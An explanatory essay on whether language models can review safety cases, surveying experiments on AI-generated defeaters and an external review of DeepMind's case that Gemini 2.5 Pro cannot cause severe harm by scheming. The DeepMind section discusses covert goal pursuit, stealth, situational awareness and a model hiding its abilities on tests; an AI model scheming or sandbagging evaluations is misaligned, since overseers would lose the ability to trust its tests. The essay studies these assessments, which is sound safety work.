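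Translation into logic is also a weak point. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes an earlier proposal in which a language model extracts statements from a safety case and a program in the logic language Prolog reasons about them. The program's conclusions depend on how accurate the extraction is, much as a proof checker's result depends on the formal statement.

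Real safety cases also contain many conclusions that don't strictly follow from their premises. For example, engineers may argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on their list. The conclusion follows if they add the premise that the list is complete, but then somebody has to judge whether it is. Making the logic stricter often just moves the doubt into the evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) say in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that checking the evidence, assumptions and justifications requires human judgement, which they acknowledge is fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

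### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this judgement. They used four models from 2024 and 2025 and four GSN cases that people had written, for systems including a pump for pain medication and part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard:

1. **Comprehension:** the reviewer can trace each claim to its support.
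2. **Well-formedness:** the tree has no structural errors.
3. **Expressive sufficiency:** the argument is complete and clear enough to understand.
4. **Criticism and defeat:** the premises are convincing enough to support the conclusions.

With three styles of prompt and five runs of each combination, this produced 960 reviews.

The models marked each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). They hardly agreed on individual cases, although their average marks all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 and was below zero in nine of twelve comparisons. This measure treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, so it exaggerates small differences. Even so, someone asking which of two cases was weaker could easily have got different answers from different models.

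One of the researchers then rated all 960 reviews, again with 1 as the best score. DeepSeek-R1 did best when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Its criticisms of the arguments scored 1.1 for being informative but only 3.0 for being useful. Its reviews were most useful, scoring 1.9, when it checked well-formedness, which an ordinary program could do.

The pump's safety case uses the label "G3" for two different claims, only one of which is supported. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the unsupported claim, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence. All four models sometimes overlooked duplicated labels, which a few lines of code would find every time. They also raised false objections about documents that the cases mention, because they had not been given those documents.

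Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the faults in each case. Their ratings show how good the reviews looked to an expert, but not what share of the faults the models found or how often they would reject a sound argument.

### Suggesting doubts instead of giving verdicts

It may be safer to ask a model for possible defeaters than for a verdict, because an engineer can discard the bad ones. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tried this with 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or real errors.

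One of the better suggestions was that the collider's safety case relies on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. A weaker one was that the effectiveness of the car's radar and machine learning is "uncertain", with no indication of which claim this affects.

In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reports that about 52% of the defeaters specified what was wrong, where and why, while about 5% could not be fixed. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while working on safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to the cases. The people and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed.

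Viger argues that a model's mistakes in this setting create false doubt, not false confidence. That is true of each suggestion on its own, but an engineer who has worked through a long list of AI-generated doubts may feel that the search is complete. The study doesn't measure how many serious defeaters were missing from the list.

Experts also disagreed about the quality of the suggestions. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed a dataset of 172 defeaters, one more than the original study reported. Two reviewers had given each defeater separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for what it challenged, where it applied and why it mattered. On why a defeater mattered, they gave the same score to 42 of the 75 cruise-control defeaters (56%) and 61 of the 97 collider defeaters (63%). Chance would have produced about 57% agreement in both cases, because both reviewers gave most reasons the top score. They agreed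 somewhat better on where the defeaters applied.

To reduce this disagreement, Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike and tested it on disputed ones. Its average score was 0.84 out of 1, but this seems to count a match with either reviewer as correct, which is easy to achieve when the two disagree. Compared with one reviewer at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It is more consistent than the reviewers, but mostly because it gave the top score in 169 of 184 ratings, while they did so in 102 and 125.

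### NASA's objections

Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown that the proposed uses were effective. ("Assurance argument" is a broader term than "safety case" and also covers properties such as security.) Eight of the works included a test. Some tests were quizzes about notation, with answers available in online manuals. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written.

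Reproducing a published defeater is weak evidence of skill, because the model may have seen it in training. The published cases are also small academic examples that leave out much of what a real certification requires. In one test, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 claims about the Large Hadron Collider. That score provides little information about defeaters that both the model and the human authors missed, because nobody knows how many defeaters there are.

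Graydon and Lehman also question what a model should be compared with, since a printed checklist might serve engineers as well if the model mainly repeats common patterns of doubt. Supervising a model's output is also a different task from building an argument, and researchers have hardly studied that supervision in this setting. Writing a safety case forces engineers to think about how their system could fail, and they might be tempted to skip that thinking if a tool does the writing. Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases, similarly says in the talk *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better* (2025) that one kind of good safety case is good because people struggled to write it.

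These objections show that the tests up to May 2025 couldn't have distinguished a good reviewer from a bad one, but not that models are bad reviewers. The later study by Yu and colleagues avoids the quizzes but still has no set of known correct answers.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

All these tests concern engineered products with known ways of failing. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two main claims:

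1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows from these claims, as a logic program could confirm instantly. Six people then spent about four person-months on everything else.

The reviewers first studied safety-case methods, which were new to some of them. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and listed doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. Next, they examined what the case was meant to cover and drew up their own model of the deployed system, because DeepMind hadn't provided one. Two reviewers each checked the logic of a different branch, then criticised each other's work. Others read the cited sources, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases,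 which are structured arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion.

The team's combined lists from the first readings already included many of the problems. More experienced members spotted more of them. Some early doubts were later lost. For example, the later structured review never developed the concern that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, when it could be partial.

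The paper's top-level claim is that a model X, used in a deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The paper discusses only harm through scheming, so the claim is much broader than the argument for it. The summary uses the weaker wording "almost certainly incapable". X and Y are placeholders, but the evidence concerns particular models.

DeepMind's paper doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, such as more than $1 billion in losses or more than 100 deaths from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A reviewer can't judge whether oversight is sufficient without knowing which.

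DeepMind attached test results directly to claims without explaining why the results support them. One claim, that the test tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming, needs its own argument. Another is that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. As a counterexample, they cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update disrupted 8.5 million computers. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error at Knight Capital, cost about $460 million, which is below their own threshold for severe harm.

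The reviewers also objected to the either-or form of the second main claim. They argued that a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause severe harm. For instance, a model with little situational awareness could find the information it needs in its prompt. This is an objection to the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, since the inference from that premise is valid. If they are right, the safety case must show that the model lacks both abilities, which is harder than showing that it lacks at least one. Suppose the tests justify 90% confidence that the model lacks stealth and 90% confidence that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two are independent. Then the chance that it lacks at least one is 99%, but the chance that it lacks both is only 81%.

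The reviewers asked how much more likely each test result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without some ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it half the time, perhaps because it is bad at using the tools or is hiding what it can do. Someone who starts 50% confident that the model lacks the ability should be about 66% confident after one failure. Nine independent failures would raise this to 99.7%, but nine failures on versions of the same task might barely raise it above 66%.

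DeepMind's tests of situational awareness raise a similar problem. Nine of the 11 tasks depend on the model noticing that it has to change a configuration file. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show this behaviour, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the situational awareness that would matter in use, where it might also have memory and other tools.

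DeepMind had already acknowledged ten of the 20 defeaters that the reviewers list, so the external review added ten. The reviewers applied the standards of a deployment decision, but they were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it only as research. If it was only research, some of the gaps are less serious. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and attribute its gaps to the state of the field. Bloomfield, one of the six reviewers, had helped to develop the method they used, and a team using a different method might have found different faults.

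### Checking without an answer key

The experiments with language models are only loosely comparable to this review. They used older models, so their results probably understate what current ones can do, but their tasks were also narrower. Yu and colleagues gave the models a written case and asked for criticism, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had to read the cited sources, look for historical counterexamples and work out what system the case was about. A current AI agent could attempt all of this, but none of these experiments tested it.

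Researchers could create a partial answer key by planting faults in safety cases, as Ospanov and colleagues did with Olympiad proofs. A missing definition or a circular argument would be easy to plant and to score. Realistic gaps in the evidence are harder to plant because the experimenter has to think of them first, so the answer key would leave out the most worrying gaps, which nobody has thought of.

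Comparing the findings of two reviewers who work separately also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with ten in common. The second reviewer caught half of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer also caught half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total, and five remain after both reviews. This estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same faults, which is likely for two language models with similar training. It also requires agreement on what counts as a fault, and the scores for the cruise-control defeaters suggest that even experts may not agree.

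Even a complete list of faults would not show whether the system is safe enough. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers usually want the chance of a failure that could cause severe harm to be around one in a billion, and that no known method can establish this by testing a system's behaviour alone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) leaves open whether any practical method could justify the very high confidence that the most serious harms would require.
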